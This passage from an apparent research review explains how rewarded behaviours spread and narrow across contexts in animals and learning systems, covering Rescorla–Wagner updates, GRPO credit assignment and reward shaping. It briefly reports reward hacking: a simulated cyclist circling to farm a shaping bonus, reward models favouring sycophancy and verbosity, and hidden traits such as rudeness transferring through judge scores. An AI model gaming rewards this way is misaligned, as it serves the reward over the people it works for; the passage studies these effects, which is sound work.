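Shepard derived the curve from the learner's uncertainty. Suppose an animal finds that one berry is edible. Edible berries occupy some region of the space, but the animal does not know how large it is. In one dimension, if the region has length $s$ and the first berry is equally likely to lie anywhere in it, a berry at distance $d$ is also inside with probability $1 - d/s$, or zero if $d$ exceeds $s$. The animal has to average this probability over all possible lengths. If lengths have the probability density $s\,e^{-s/\mu}/\mu^2$, the average is exactly $e^{-d/\mu}$, and *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) notes that various other assumptions also typically give an exponential decline. Some widening is therefore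 a sensible response to a single example on this account. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, extend the account to the narrowing phase by adding that as the learner finds out which other stimuli have the same consequence, its gradient should move towards the true probability of that consequence at each point.

The law has held up well for such a broad claim. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* found exponential gradients for distance and direction from a landmark. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* tested the law on photographs, using 605,019 human judgments of similarity and generalisation. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects to mammals and concluded that patterns of generalisation are largely independent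 of the animal group.

Exponential generalisation curves fit awkwardly with Spence's account of peak shift. If excitation and inhibition both followed exponential curves of the same width, the peak would stay at the rewarded stimulus, because both curves would shrink in the same proportion on the side away from the unrewarded stimulus. Spence's account does predict a shift if the curves are bell-shaped, with rounded tops. Errors in perceiving the stimulus could round off an exponential peak, which may reconcile exponential generalisation with his account.

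*The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, a later paper, argues that complex visual or linguistic material is unlikely to fit naturally into a space with a few dimensions. It instead rederives the law from information distance, roughly the length of the shortest program that would turn one item into the other, and leaves open whether real generalisation between such items follows the law.

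Shepard's original formula also covers only one example. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) describes an extension by Tenenbaum and Griffiths in which generalisation narrows as positive examples accumulate, even without negative ones. Suppose a learner at first thinks it equally likely that a behaviour is rewarded in a small region or in one three times as large that contains it. If examples come at random from the true region, each example inside the small region is three times as probable if that region is the true one. The probability of the large region falls to 25% after one such example and to under 4% after three. Human judgments fit this pattern, so generalisation can narrow without contrast. Pavlov's thousand repetitions do not fit it well if each counts as a new example, but a dog may well not treat a repeated tone as new.

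### From animals to artificial networks

Simple artificial learners can reproduce both of Pavlov's phases. *SSCC TD* simulated his experiment in which food followed a luminous circle but not a luminous square, using temporal-difference learning, which adjusts predictions of reward according to their errors. The simulated animal at first responded a little to both shapes and later only to the circle. Error correction can therefore produce the sequence without waves of excitation in a cortex. How widely such a learner generalises, however, depends on how it represents the stimuli. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* shows this dependence in another small network, whose nearly exponential generalisation gradient follows from assumptions about representation that match a special case of Shepard's theory.

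The researchers chose the representation in both models. A large network learns its own representation during training, and it may represent two prompts very differently even if they look alike to a person. The pigeon gradients therefore don't provide a numerical estimate of how broadly a language model will generalise a learned behaviour.

In animals, reward alone usually leaves a behaviour broad, and experience of non-reward narrows it. This evidence on contrast probably carries over better to models, at least as a hypothesis. But the animal experiments varied one or two features and held the rest constant, while two sets of training prompts usually differ in many ways, including length, topic and format. A model could come to rely on any of these differences, much as the pigeons that always heard the tone relied on the lit key.

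## Theory of why reward in one context changes behaviour in another

Both of Pavlov's phases, widening and then narrowing, follow from assuming that the agent predicts reward from features of its situation and that some of those features occur in more than one context. A feature here is a number describing one aspect of a context, such as 1 if a prompt contains a question and 0 if it doesn't.

### The error-correcting update

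Let $V(s)$ be the reward an agent expects if it shows a certain behaviour in context $s$. Suppose the agent computes this value by giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, which in vector notation is

$$V(s) = w \cdot f(s)$$

After showing the behaviour in context A and receiving reward $r$, the agent adjusts its weights in proportion to its error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(r - V(A))\,f(A)$$

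Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. Only the features present in A change their weights, but B may have some of the same features. Taking the product with $f(B)$ gives the effect on B:

$$\Delta V(B) = \alpha\,(r - V(A))\; f(A)\cdot f(B)$$

If every feature is 0 or 1, $f(A)\cdot f(B)$ is the number of features that A and B have in common. In a table with one entry per state, states share no features, so reward in one state doesn't change the values in the others. If A and B share any features, an unexpectedly high reward for a behaviour in A also raises the value of that behaviour in B, even if the agent has never been in B.

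The value in A changes by the same formula, with $f(A)\cdot f(A)$ in place of $f(A)\cdot f(B)$. If an agent starts with zero weights and trains only in A, the ratio of its value in B to its value in A therefore stays constant at $\frac{f(A)\cdot f(B)}{f(A)\cdot f(A)}$. This is the spread ratio, applied to values instead of rates.

Psychologists know this update as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 as a model of conditioning in animals. Each feature stands for a stimulus, and its weight is the stimulus's "associative strength". The strengths of all the stimuli present add up to one prediction, and the animal learns only when that total is wrong. Rescorla and Wagner wanted to explain blocking. A rabbit learns to close its inner eyelid at a tone that comes before a puff of air. The experimenter then presents a light with the tone, and the puff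 still follows. When the light later appears alone, the rabbit hardly responds. The tone already predicted the puff, so there was almost no error to teach the rabbit about the light.

### Two contexts with one shared feature

Suppose A and B share one feature and each has one of its own, so that $f(A) = (1,1,0)$ and $f(B) = (1,0,1)$. For the model that learned to search, A might be an obscure question and B an easy one, and the shared feature is that both are questions. The reward for the behaviour is 1 in A and 0 in B, and all weights start at zero.

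If the agent trains equally on both contexts in small steps at rate $a$, the values change as follows:

$$\frac{dV(A)}{dt} = a\,[\,2(1 - V(A)) - V(B)\,], \qquad \frac{dV(B)}{dt} = a\,[\,(1 - V(A)) - 2V(B)\,]$$

Adding the two equations shows that $V(A)+V(B)$ approaches its final value of 1 at rate $3a$. Subtracting them shows that $V(A)-V(B)$ approaches 1 at rate $a$. The solution is

$$V(A) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-at} + e^{-3at}\right), \qquad V(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-at} - e^{-3at}\right)$$

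| Training time ($at$) | $V(A)$ | $V(B)$ | $V(B)/V(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The value in B rises to 0.19 and then returns to zero, although the rewards stay the same throughout. At the peak, the value in A is 0.62. The rise and fall occur because the agent learns what the two contexts have in common three times as fast as it learns what distinguishes them. If an alternative action always earned 0.1, the behaviour would look like the better choice in B from about $at = 0.13$ to $at = 1.57$, and the worse one after that.

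The ratio in the last column falls from the start, while $V(B)$ is still rising, so a reader using the ratio alone would conclude that narrowing begins earlier than it does.

More overlap makes the effect larger. With nine shared features instead of one, the two rates are $19a$ and $a$, and $V(B)$ reaches 0.40 when $V(A)$ is 0.55. The agent then spends most of its training learning to tell the contexts apart, which is consistent with the trouble Pavlov's dogs had distinguishing a white circle from a pale grey one.

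If the agent instead trains on A alone, $V(A)$ approaches 1 and $V(B)$ settles at 0.5. Further training on A changes neither value, since no error remains in A, so in this model it never narrows the behaviour. If the agent then starts to train equally on both contexts, $V(B)$ falls to zero, but $V(A)$ dips to about 0.90 before it recovers. A designer who saw only the dip might conclude that training on B was damaging the wanted behaviour and stop too early. If the agent switched to B alone, $V(A)$ would fall to 0.75 and stay there.

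Blocking can make generalisation from A to B complete. Suppose the agent has already learned, in a context with only the shared feature, that the behaviour earns 1. Its prediction in A is then already correct, so A's own feature gains no weight, and the agent expects the full reward of 1 in B as well.

After equal training on A and B, the final weights are $\tfrac13$ for the shared feature, $\tfrac23$ for A's own and $-\tfrac13$ for B's own. The value in B is zero only because B's own feature cancels the shared one. In a third context that has the shared feature and neither of the others, the value rises to 0.33 and stays there. An agent can therefore stop showing a behaviour in every context where it had contrast experience and still show it in new ones. The behaviour could also return in B if something hid B's distinguishing feature. This may be why Pavlov's dog salivated again at the 812-hertz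 tone when it heard bubbling water, although the rule doesn't explain why that sound would hide anything.

### Broad and narrow features

How far a behaviour spreads depends on how much of the space of contexts each feature covers. Contexts can be pictured as points on a map and features as overlapping circles, where a feature is 1 for the contexts inside its circle. Training at one point changes the value at every other point that shares a circle with it, and the change is larger when the points share more circles. Large circles make learning generalise broadly, while long thin shapes make it generalise mainly in one direction.

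A standard textbook demonstration trains a linear learner on a square wave, a function that is flat, jumps to a higher level and drops back. Separate runs use narrow, medium or broad intervals as features, with about 50 features over the whole range in each run. After 10 examples, each example has changed the learned function over a wide stretch of the line when the features are broad, but only at nearby points when they are narrow. After 10,240 examples, the three learned functions look almost alike. Feature width strongly affects how a behaviour generalises early on but has little effect on the final result, because the fineness of the final distinctions depends more on the number of features than on their width.

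This holds only if some feature differs between the contexts. If A and B have identical features, the behaviour always has the same value in both, and training equally on both moves that value to the average reward of 0.5. Contrast experience then lowers the behaviour's value in both contexts, which is closer to suppression than narrowing.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

A neural network computes its own features in its hidden layers. The same equation applies for a small training step, but the gradient, which measures how much each parameter affects the output, replaces $f$. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) uses this idea to define interference between states, measured by how a training step on one input changes the error on another.

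Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how learning proceeds in deep linear networks. These have a hidden layer but no nonlinear units, so they can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Depth changes only the course of learning. In one of their examples the network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Saxe and colleagues split the training data into independent distinctions, such as animals against plants and birds against fish. Each distinction has a strength $s$ (a singular value of the matrix that correlates inputs with outputs), and broad distinctions have larger strengths because they account for more of the data. Starting from a small initial value $\epsilon$, the network learns a distinction of strength $s$ in a time of roughly

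$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Take two invented distinctions of strength 3 and 1, both starting at 0.001. At $t = 2\tau$ their formula for the whole learning curve puts the stronger distinction at 98% of its final value and the weaker at 5%. A network without the hidden layer would have reached 86% on both. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), an earlier paper on the same networks, describes the resulting pattern of long plateaus followed by rapid improvement.

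After the network has learned that salmon are animals, but before it has learned to separate fish from birds, its prediction that a salmon can fly gets stronger. The prediction weakens once the network learns that distinction. No training example paired salmon with flying. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations, and they prove that a network without a hidden layer never produces them.

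The two-context example has no hidden layer but still over-generalises because A and B share input features. This is consistent with the proof by Saxe and colleagues, which assumes uncorrelated inputs, so canary and salmon share no input features. Over-generalisation can therefore arise because contexts look alike, or because a deep network develops a common representation for contexts that call for similar outputs. If the same holds for language models, a behaviour could spread between prompts that have nothing visible in common.

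*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) found that networks first give the same average response to every input and only then learn to tell inputs apart. In the two-context example this average is 0.5, and with a very large overlap both values would go almost to 0.5 before they separated. One cause is the bias term, a parameter that a network adds whatever the input, so that it acts as a feature common to all contexts. Similarity between inputs has the same effect. An image network without bias terms still went through the averaging phase on eight classes of handwritten digits, but the phase disappeared when the researchers moved each class to its own part of a larger image so that different classes no longer overlapped.

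Rubruck and colleagues also taught people over three days which plants belonged to which planets. Early on, they applied the most widely shared labels too often, as the networks did. The comparison is qualitative and can't show whether people did this because of how they learn or because the pictures resembled each other.

All of these experiments used supervised training, which supplies the right answer for every input no matter what the learner does. The exact theory also does not cover nonlinear units, although *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends it to ReLU networks, a common nonlinear type, by building them from linear modules.

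### Features that are easy to extract

In the linear model, doubling a feature's size makes its contribution to $V$ grow four times as fast at first, because the size multiplies both the weight update and the prediction. A feature that a pretrained language model represents prominently should likewise receive a disproportionate share of the credit for a reward.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found this bias in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, to train the model to continue film reviews from their openings. They rewarded a positive continuation if a target cue was present and a negative one if it was absent. In one task, the target cue was a rating above 6 out of 10, and it usually appeared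 with an irrelevant cue, the word "review" after the rating. They measured how extractable each cue was by how easily a simple classifier could detect it in the model's representations.

When the two cues always occurred together in training, the reward did not favour either, and GPT-2 tended to rely on the one that was easier to extract. Cruz and colleagues then added contrast experience, in the form of prompts with only the irrelevant cue, where a positive tone lowered the reward. How many the model needed to do well on these prompts depended on the target cue. They had to make up 1% of the training prompts when the target was fairly easy to extract, 5% in the rating task, and 50% in the task with the hardest target. In the hardest task, that much contrast also lowered the reward on prompts with both cues. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write negative text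 regardless of the prompt, which would be suppression of the positive tone.

The experiments tested one pair of cues at a time and excluded runs in which training failed. They also used a separate run for each amount of contrast, so the results show how far the behaviour had spread by the end of training, but not how it widened or narrowed during training.

Later work has found similar shortcuts in reward models. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats verbosity, tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as easy cues that reward models learn in place of quality, and *DynaCF* (2026) notes that training a policy against such a reward model can amplify them. If the reward model scores long answers too highly in context B, the error term in B pushes the policy towards longer answers, so more training in B makes the behaviour worse there.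 *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds that some reward-model failures do not follow a single linear direction, so an explanation based on one shared feature with one weight will not fit every case.

Replacing the reward model with an exact check may not remove the preference for simple solutions. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) uses a mathematical model of step-by-step reasoning to argue that standard methods of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards have a simplicity bias of their own.

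### Agents that choose their own data

The two-context example assumes equal training on A and B, which on-policy training does not guarantee. As the behaviour becomes rarer in B, an on-policy agent receives fewer corrections for it there, so narrowing slows.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed this in a task with two contexts and two actions, where action 1 earns reward in context 1 and action 2 in context 2. The policy has one parameter for each context and a shared parameter that favours one action in both. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the probabilities of the right action in each context, on-policy training gives

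$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1\,(2g_1 - g_2), \qquad \text{where } g_i = J_i(1-J_i)$$

The $g_2$ in the brackets is the effect of learning in context 2. If $J_1$ starts at 0.1 and $J_2$ at 0.5, then $g_2$ is 0.25 and $2g_1$ is only 0.18, so $J_1$ falls. The agent takes action 2 more often in context 1, even though action 2 earns nothing there and action 1 would earn as much as action 2 does in context 2.

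The behaviour does eventually narrow, but this can take a very long time. Once the agent has mastered context 2, $J_1$ grows at a rate proportional to $J_1^2$ while it is small. Under supervised training the rate is proportional to $J_1$, so at $J_1 = 0.01$ recovery is 100 times slower with on-policy reward. The agent almost never tries the right action, so it is almost never rewarded for it. In simulations that began with low performance, about a fifth of on-policy runs went through an extremely flat plateau of this kind. Giving each context its own parameters removed the problem, as did choosing actions at random during training. Schaul and colleagues used exact average updates, so sampling noise did not cause these plateaus, but it can cause others. In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) found plateaus in value learning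 that come from seeing only a sample of the possible episodes.

The overlap between contexts can also change during training, because the network keeps revising its features. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes overlap with a matrix of how updating each state's value affects the values of the other states. The matrix has rank one if a single parameter sets all the values and full rank if each state has its own table entry. The paper hypothesises that interference between states weakens during temporal-difference training. If so, a behaviour learned late should spread less than one learned early, and a spread ratio predicted from the untrained network would be too high.

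### Behaviours that cost nothing

In the two-context example, the agent narrows the behaviour because its prediction of reward in B is wrong. Methods such as PPO train the policy directly, and what matters to them is whether the behaviour earns more or less than the alternative. If the agent shows the behaviour in B with probability $p$, the average push on its log-odds from training in B is proportional to

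$$p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{behaviour}} - R_{\text{alternative}})$$

If an agent earns the same reward in context B whether or not it performs the behaviour, training in B does nothing to lower the behaviour, while training in context A still raises it through the shared parameters. The redundant searches in Tang and colleagues' run fit this case.

A small penalty only weakly discourages a behaviour. If searching raises reward by 0.5 on obscure questions and lowers it by 0.01 on easy ones, the push towards searching is 50 times stronger than the push against it at equal values of $p$. The factor $p(1-p)$ also shrinks as the behaviour becomes near-certain, from 0.25 when the model searches on half of the easy questions to about 0.01 when it searches on 99% of them. The same penalty therefore works about 25 times more slowly if developers add it when the model searches on 99% of easy questions rather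 than half.

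## Theory of how credit assignment and reward shaping set a behaviour's scope

A behaviour that earns reward in one context can spread to others because the agent uses shared parameters across contexts. Credit assignment determines which of the agent's actions a reward strengthens in the first place. Most credit assignment rules are coarse, so they also strengthen actions that did nothing to earn the reward.

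### Coarse credit

One long-established rule for assigning credit uses eligibility traces. Each action leaves a trace that shrinks by a fixed factor at every later step. When a reward arrives, the agent adjusts the value of each past action in proportion to its remaining trace. If the factor is 0.9, an action ten steps before the last one gets 35% as much credit as the last one. *XCS with Eligibility Traces* (Drugowitsch and Barry) notes that traces carry reward back to earlier actions faster. But because a trace depends only on when an action occurred, an action that didn't help can still get credit.

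Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, does not even use timing. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and an answer with reward $R_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Every token of the answer gets this same number. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. Training then pushes up every token of the right answers with an advantage of 1.73 and pushes down every token of the wrong ones with −0.58. If a right answer opens with a needless compliment, the compliment gets 1.73 too.

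*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every token gets the same credit when only the finished answer earns reward and there is no discounting. *Self-Credit* (2026) adds that GRPO's probability ratios and clipping can still give tokens different gradients, but these differences do not reflect what each action contributed.

The problem gets worse when developers add several rewards together. *Zoom-Zero* (2025), a paper on answering questions about videos, gives an example with one reward for locating the right moment and another for answering correctly. One response scored 0 for locating the moment but had an advantage of 0.06, while another scored 0.8 but had an advantage of −0.58. Training would make the tokens that pointed to the wrong moment more likely and the ones that pointed close to the right moment less likely.

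Coarse credit does not systematically strengthen a useless habit. Training reinforces a needless compliment when it appears in right answers and weakens it when it appears in wrong ones. If the compliment is unrelated to success, these effects cancel on average, though not exactly in any one batch. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's update into the token's own contribution and "aliased credit" from all the others. If 1,000 tokens contributed independently and equally to the score, the variance of the total would be 1,000 times that of one token's contribution. A habit can therefore become stronger or weaker by chance, especially in a short training run.

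### Habits that accompany success

A habit grows steadily if it covaries with reward, meaning that answers with the habit score higher on average than answers without it. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a share $p$ of answers has the habit and these answers always score $\delta$ more than the rest, the log-odds of the habit rise by $\delta$ per update. For a small $\delta$ the change in the share is about

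$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

and the right-hand side is the covariance between the habit and the reward. With $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the habit goes from 10% of answers to 50% in 22 updates, because $\ln 9 / 0.1 = 22$. After another 22 it reaches 90%.

A habit can become more common during training without causing any of the success. Suppose a model has two methods for a problem, one that always scores 0.6 and another that always scores 0.5, and it ends its answer with "I hope this helps" only when it uses the better one. As training makes the better method more common, the phrase becomes more common too.

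This growth continues only while the gap in reward lasts, and the gap can close when an exact check gives a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose 10% of answers show the habit at first, these are right 60% of the time and the others 50%, and training moves probability from wrong answers to right ones until no wrong ones remain. The habit's share then rises only to $0.06/(0.06+0.45)$, or 11.8%.

The position of the habit in the answer also matters. A closing phrase can't change the result of an exact check, because the solution is already written. On average, training therefore doesn't change the probability of the phrase after a given solution, and the phrase becomes more common only because the method does. However, because tokens share parameters, an update to the method's tokens can also change the probability of the closing phrase. An opening phrase can affect the score because later tokens depend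 on it. For example, "Let's check each step" improves the score if the model tends to work carefully after writing it.

Neither limit applies if a reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any answer containing the phrase. This reward gap persists however common the phrase becomes, and the phrase itself earns the reward wherever it appears. A biased reward model therefore produces useless habits more reliably than coarse credit assignment combined with an exact check.

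Several recent methods assign credit more finely. *DRACO* (2026) gives each step of a long task its own advantage. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) raises a token's advantage if the token's probability rises once the model has read a scoring rubric, and lowers it if the probability falls. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that brings back eligibility traces. Finer credit should reduce drift caused by luck, but it can't remove a habit that the reward favours, and using a rubric may introduce new preferences.

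### Traits that never appear in the rewarded text

In the examples so far, the rewarded answers contain the habit. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a trait can spread through rewarded answers that do not contain it. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented words or of numbers. A judge model scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The judge was a copy of the model being trained, except that a system prompt or fine-tuning had given it a favourite animal. The lists could not contain the animal's name, and the model being trained received no text from the judge.

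Each run had a partner with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a second animal. Kim and Choi measured the preference margin $B$, the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, in answers to questions about favourite animals. To a first approximation, one GRPO step changes it by

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_c A(c)\,k(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(c)$ is the advantage of list $c$, and $k(c)$ measures how far a change of parameters that raises $B$ also raises the probability of $c$. This $k$ does the same work as the overlap $f(A)\cdot f(B)$ in the linear model. The trait should spread if the judge gives higher scores to lists that happen to share parameters with it. The lists did carry traces of the judges' animals. Judges favoured invented words whose letters overlapped with their animal's name, and each animal in a system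 prompt shifted the size of the numbers the judge favoured.

After 80 steps, Kim and Choi found transfer in 18 of the 46 combinations of model, judge, list type and animals that they could test, including one that narrowly missed their 5% false-discovery threshold. They did not detect it in the other 28, though it may still have been present. The effects were small, typically changing the ratio of the two names' probabilities by about 7% between partner runs. The animal named in sampled answers shifted in only two combinations, and neither result remained significant after correction for the number tested.

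An intervention by Kim and Choi supports the causal claim. They scored every list with both judges and trained on the average, which removed only the difference between the judges. In both combinations where they tried this, the transfer disappeared, although the policy moved as far as before. Each test used eight pairs of runs, and the p-values were 0.023 and 0.031.

No combination met their criterion when the judge was a different model from the student, either one from the other family or a larger one from the same family. Scores from these judges also contained traces of the judges' animals, but on different lists. This suggests that the trait spread through an accidental match between judge and student, so developers who use a separate model as the judge may face less of this particular risk.

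The correlation between the judges' score differences and $k$, measured before training, predicted fairly well which pairs of animals would transfer when the judges' trait came from a system prompt ($r = 0.63$), but not when it came from fine-tuning. Late in training, the sign of this correlation matched the direction of the final result in 51 of 102 recorded pairs of runs, which is no better than chance. The first-step formula is more useful for identifying the channel than for predicting the result of a long run.

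Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with traits, telling the judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. At step 80, six of the twelve combinations showed an established effect, four in the judge's direction and two against it. Where the choice implied by the answers' probabilities moved with the judge, it moved by at most one percentage point. In one combination, the shift towards rudeness was established partway through training but not at the end.

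That decline is not evidence of narrowing, because rudeness could not appear in the rewarded lists, which leaves no rate in the rewarded context for comparison. The spread ratio is undefined for the same reason. The judges' scores were also much more detailed than the marks out of ten that a developer might use. Replacing the scores with their rank order made no detectable difference in two combinations, but marks out of ten would produce many ties and so preserve less of that order.

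### Over-general rules in classifier systems

A learning classifier system is an older kind of reinforcement learner that holds a population of if–then rules. A genetic algorithm copies and varies the fittest rules. A rule can ignore some features of the situation. For example, "if the prompt is a question, search" applies to both hard and easy questions. In traditional systems, a rule's fitness is its strength, which is roughly the average reward it earns.

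Suppose this rule earns 100 in 80% of the cases it covers and 0 in the rest, so its strength is 80. A second rule, to answer directly, covers only the remaining 20% and always earns 50. When both apply, the system follows the stronger rule and earns 0 instead of 50. Kovacs calls rules like the first one strong overgeneral rules in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (2004), and describes them as the Achilles' heel of traditional systems in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (2001).

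This problem depends on the reward function. If the correct rule earned 100, as correct actions do elsewhere, it would exceed 80 and the system would choose correctly. Kovacs calls unequal rewards of this kind biases, and notes that sequential tasks of any complexity have highly biased value functions. Discounting alone produces a biased value function, because a correct action close to the goal has a higher value than one far from it.

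XCS, a system designed by Stewart Wilson, bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts its reward. The over-general rule predicts 80 and is off by 20 in 80% of cases and by 80 in the rest, a mean error of $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 80 = 32$. The correct rule has no error, so it gets higher fitness even though it receives less reward. Kovacs showed that accuracy-based fitness can also fail when rewards vary more in some situations than in others. A correct rule whose reward is 0 or 100 at random has a mean error of 50, so it gets lower fitness than the over-general one. Because he analysed highly simplified systems, his conclusions are qualitative, and he did not estimate how often either failure occurs.

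Researchers in the late 1980s reported that some early classifier systems, which gave more specific rules an advantage in choosing actions, over-generalised at first and then became too specialised as the genetic algorithm kept running. This later specialisation resembles overfitting more than learned discrimination.

GRPO avoids the original form of the strength problem because it compares answers to the same prompt. A high reward for searching on hard questions doesn't enter the comparison on an easy one, where answering directly earns 50 and searching earns 0. Searching can still spread to the easy question through shared parameters, but the advantages computed there will discourage it.

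### Bonuses and potential-based shaping

Reward shaping can teach a useless behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning the reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed away.

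Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short path where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that finishes.

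Taking the bonus back when the agent retreats solves this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as an estimate of progress towards the goal, and add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In Klassen's example a step back now costs 4, so a round trip loses 2, exactly as it did with no bonus.

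The proof rests on a cancellation. Over three steps the discounted bonuses add up to

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

All the potentials in between cancel. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi_0$ remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other added reward of this general kind preserves the optimal policies in every task. Other changes may preserve them in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) derives the full set of changes that do.

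The theorem does not guarantee fast learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for common learning methods that store values in a table, shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting value of every action in state $s$, so the potential acts as an initial guess. A potential that sets the starting values too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

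The proof that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies covers only the states and transitions of the training task. Several policies may be optimal there, and shaping keeps them all optimal but does not determine which one the agent learns. Policies that earn equal return in training can behave very differently in a new context. With a neural network, the initial value estimates also spread through shared parameters. A designer therefore has to check the effect of a potential on new contexts directly, for example on separate validation levels of a game.

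If a needless search leaves the return unchanged, the policy that searches and the policy that doesn't are both optimal, and potential-based shaping keeps them so because it preserves the set of optimal policies. To make the needless search suboptimal, the designer has to add a penalty that does not cancel out of the return.

### Uniform and context-dependent penalties

Suppose a search raises the expected reward by 0.5 on hard questions but doesn't change it on easy ones. A penalty of 0.1 on every search leaves a net gain of 0.4 on hard questions and a loss of 0.1 on easy ones, so the best policy is to search only on hard questions. Even a uniform penalty can therefore narrow a behaviour in principle, but the difficulty arises before the agent can tell the two kinds of question apart.

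The linear model from the previous section shows this if its weights now set the log-odds of searching. Suppose hard and easy questions share nine features, and each type also has one feature of its own. Training covers both types equally, and the model starts with the same search rate on both. The first update then changes the log-odds for hard questions in proportion to ten times the net gain on hard questions plus nine times the net gain on easy ones.

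| Penalty | Net gain, hard | Net gain, easy | First push, hard | First push, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 on every search | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 on every search | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| 0.3 on easy questions only | 0.5 | −0.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

With the uniform penalty of 0.3, searching declines on hard questions too, even though it still has a net benefit there. Any uniform penalty above about 0.26 causes this decline. The agent would recover if it kept trying searches while it learned what distinguishes hard questions, but an on-policy agent that has almost stopped searching gets little evidence that searching helps. That could be why a fixed penalty on tool calls reduced the accuracy of Tang and colleagues' model, though their results don't establish the mechanism.

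The context-dependent penalty of 0.3 does not reduce the gain on hard questions. Searching increases at first on both kinds of question and later falls on the easy ones, so even a well-targeted penalty lets the behaviour spread somewhat before narrowing it. A designer who expects an immediate fall on easy questions might wrongly conclude that the penalty is too small.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a penalty's effect depends on how much rewards vary within the group. If all eight answers to an easy question are right and four of them lose 0.01 for searching, the advantages are −1 for those four and +1 for the rest. A penalty of 0.5 would give the same advantages. But if one attempt without a search is wrong, the standard deviation rises to about 0.33, and the 0.01 penalty shifts an advantage by only 0.03. A tiny uniform penalty therefore has a strong effect where every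 attempt succeeds and a weak one where success varies, which is close to what a designer wants from a context-dependent penalty.

A penalty on searching works only while the model still tries answering both with and without search. If it searches on 99% of attempts, then in 92% of groups of eight, every attempt uses search. When all the answers in such a group are right, they get the same score, and the group has no effect on how often the model searches. Developers who add the penalty late may first have to force some attempts without search.

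A context-dependent penalty also requires deciding where the behaviour is unnecessary. The final reward alone can't determine this because, as *TACO* (2026) points out, outcome-based credit can't separate a tool call's contribution from the correctness of the whole attempt. Comparing attempts with and without the tool estimates that contribution directly, but requires extra attempts. If the estimate is wrong, the model learns the wrong limits on the behaviour and may stop searching on questions that require it.

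## Experiments with small agents in mazes and games

When a language model searches on questions where it shouldn't, it could be responding to almost anything those questions have in common. Small simulated agents are easier to study because researchers can build a world in which only a few features correlate with reward, then change one of them.

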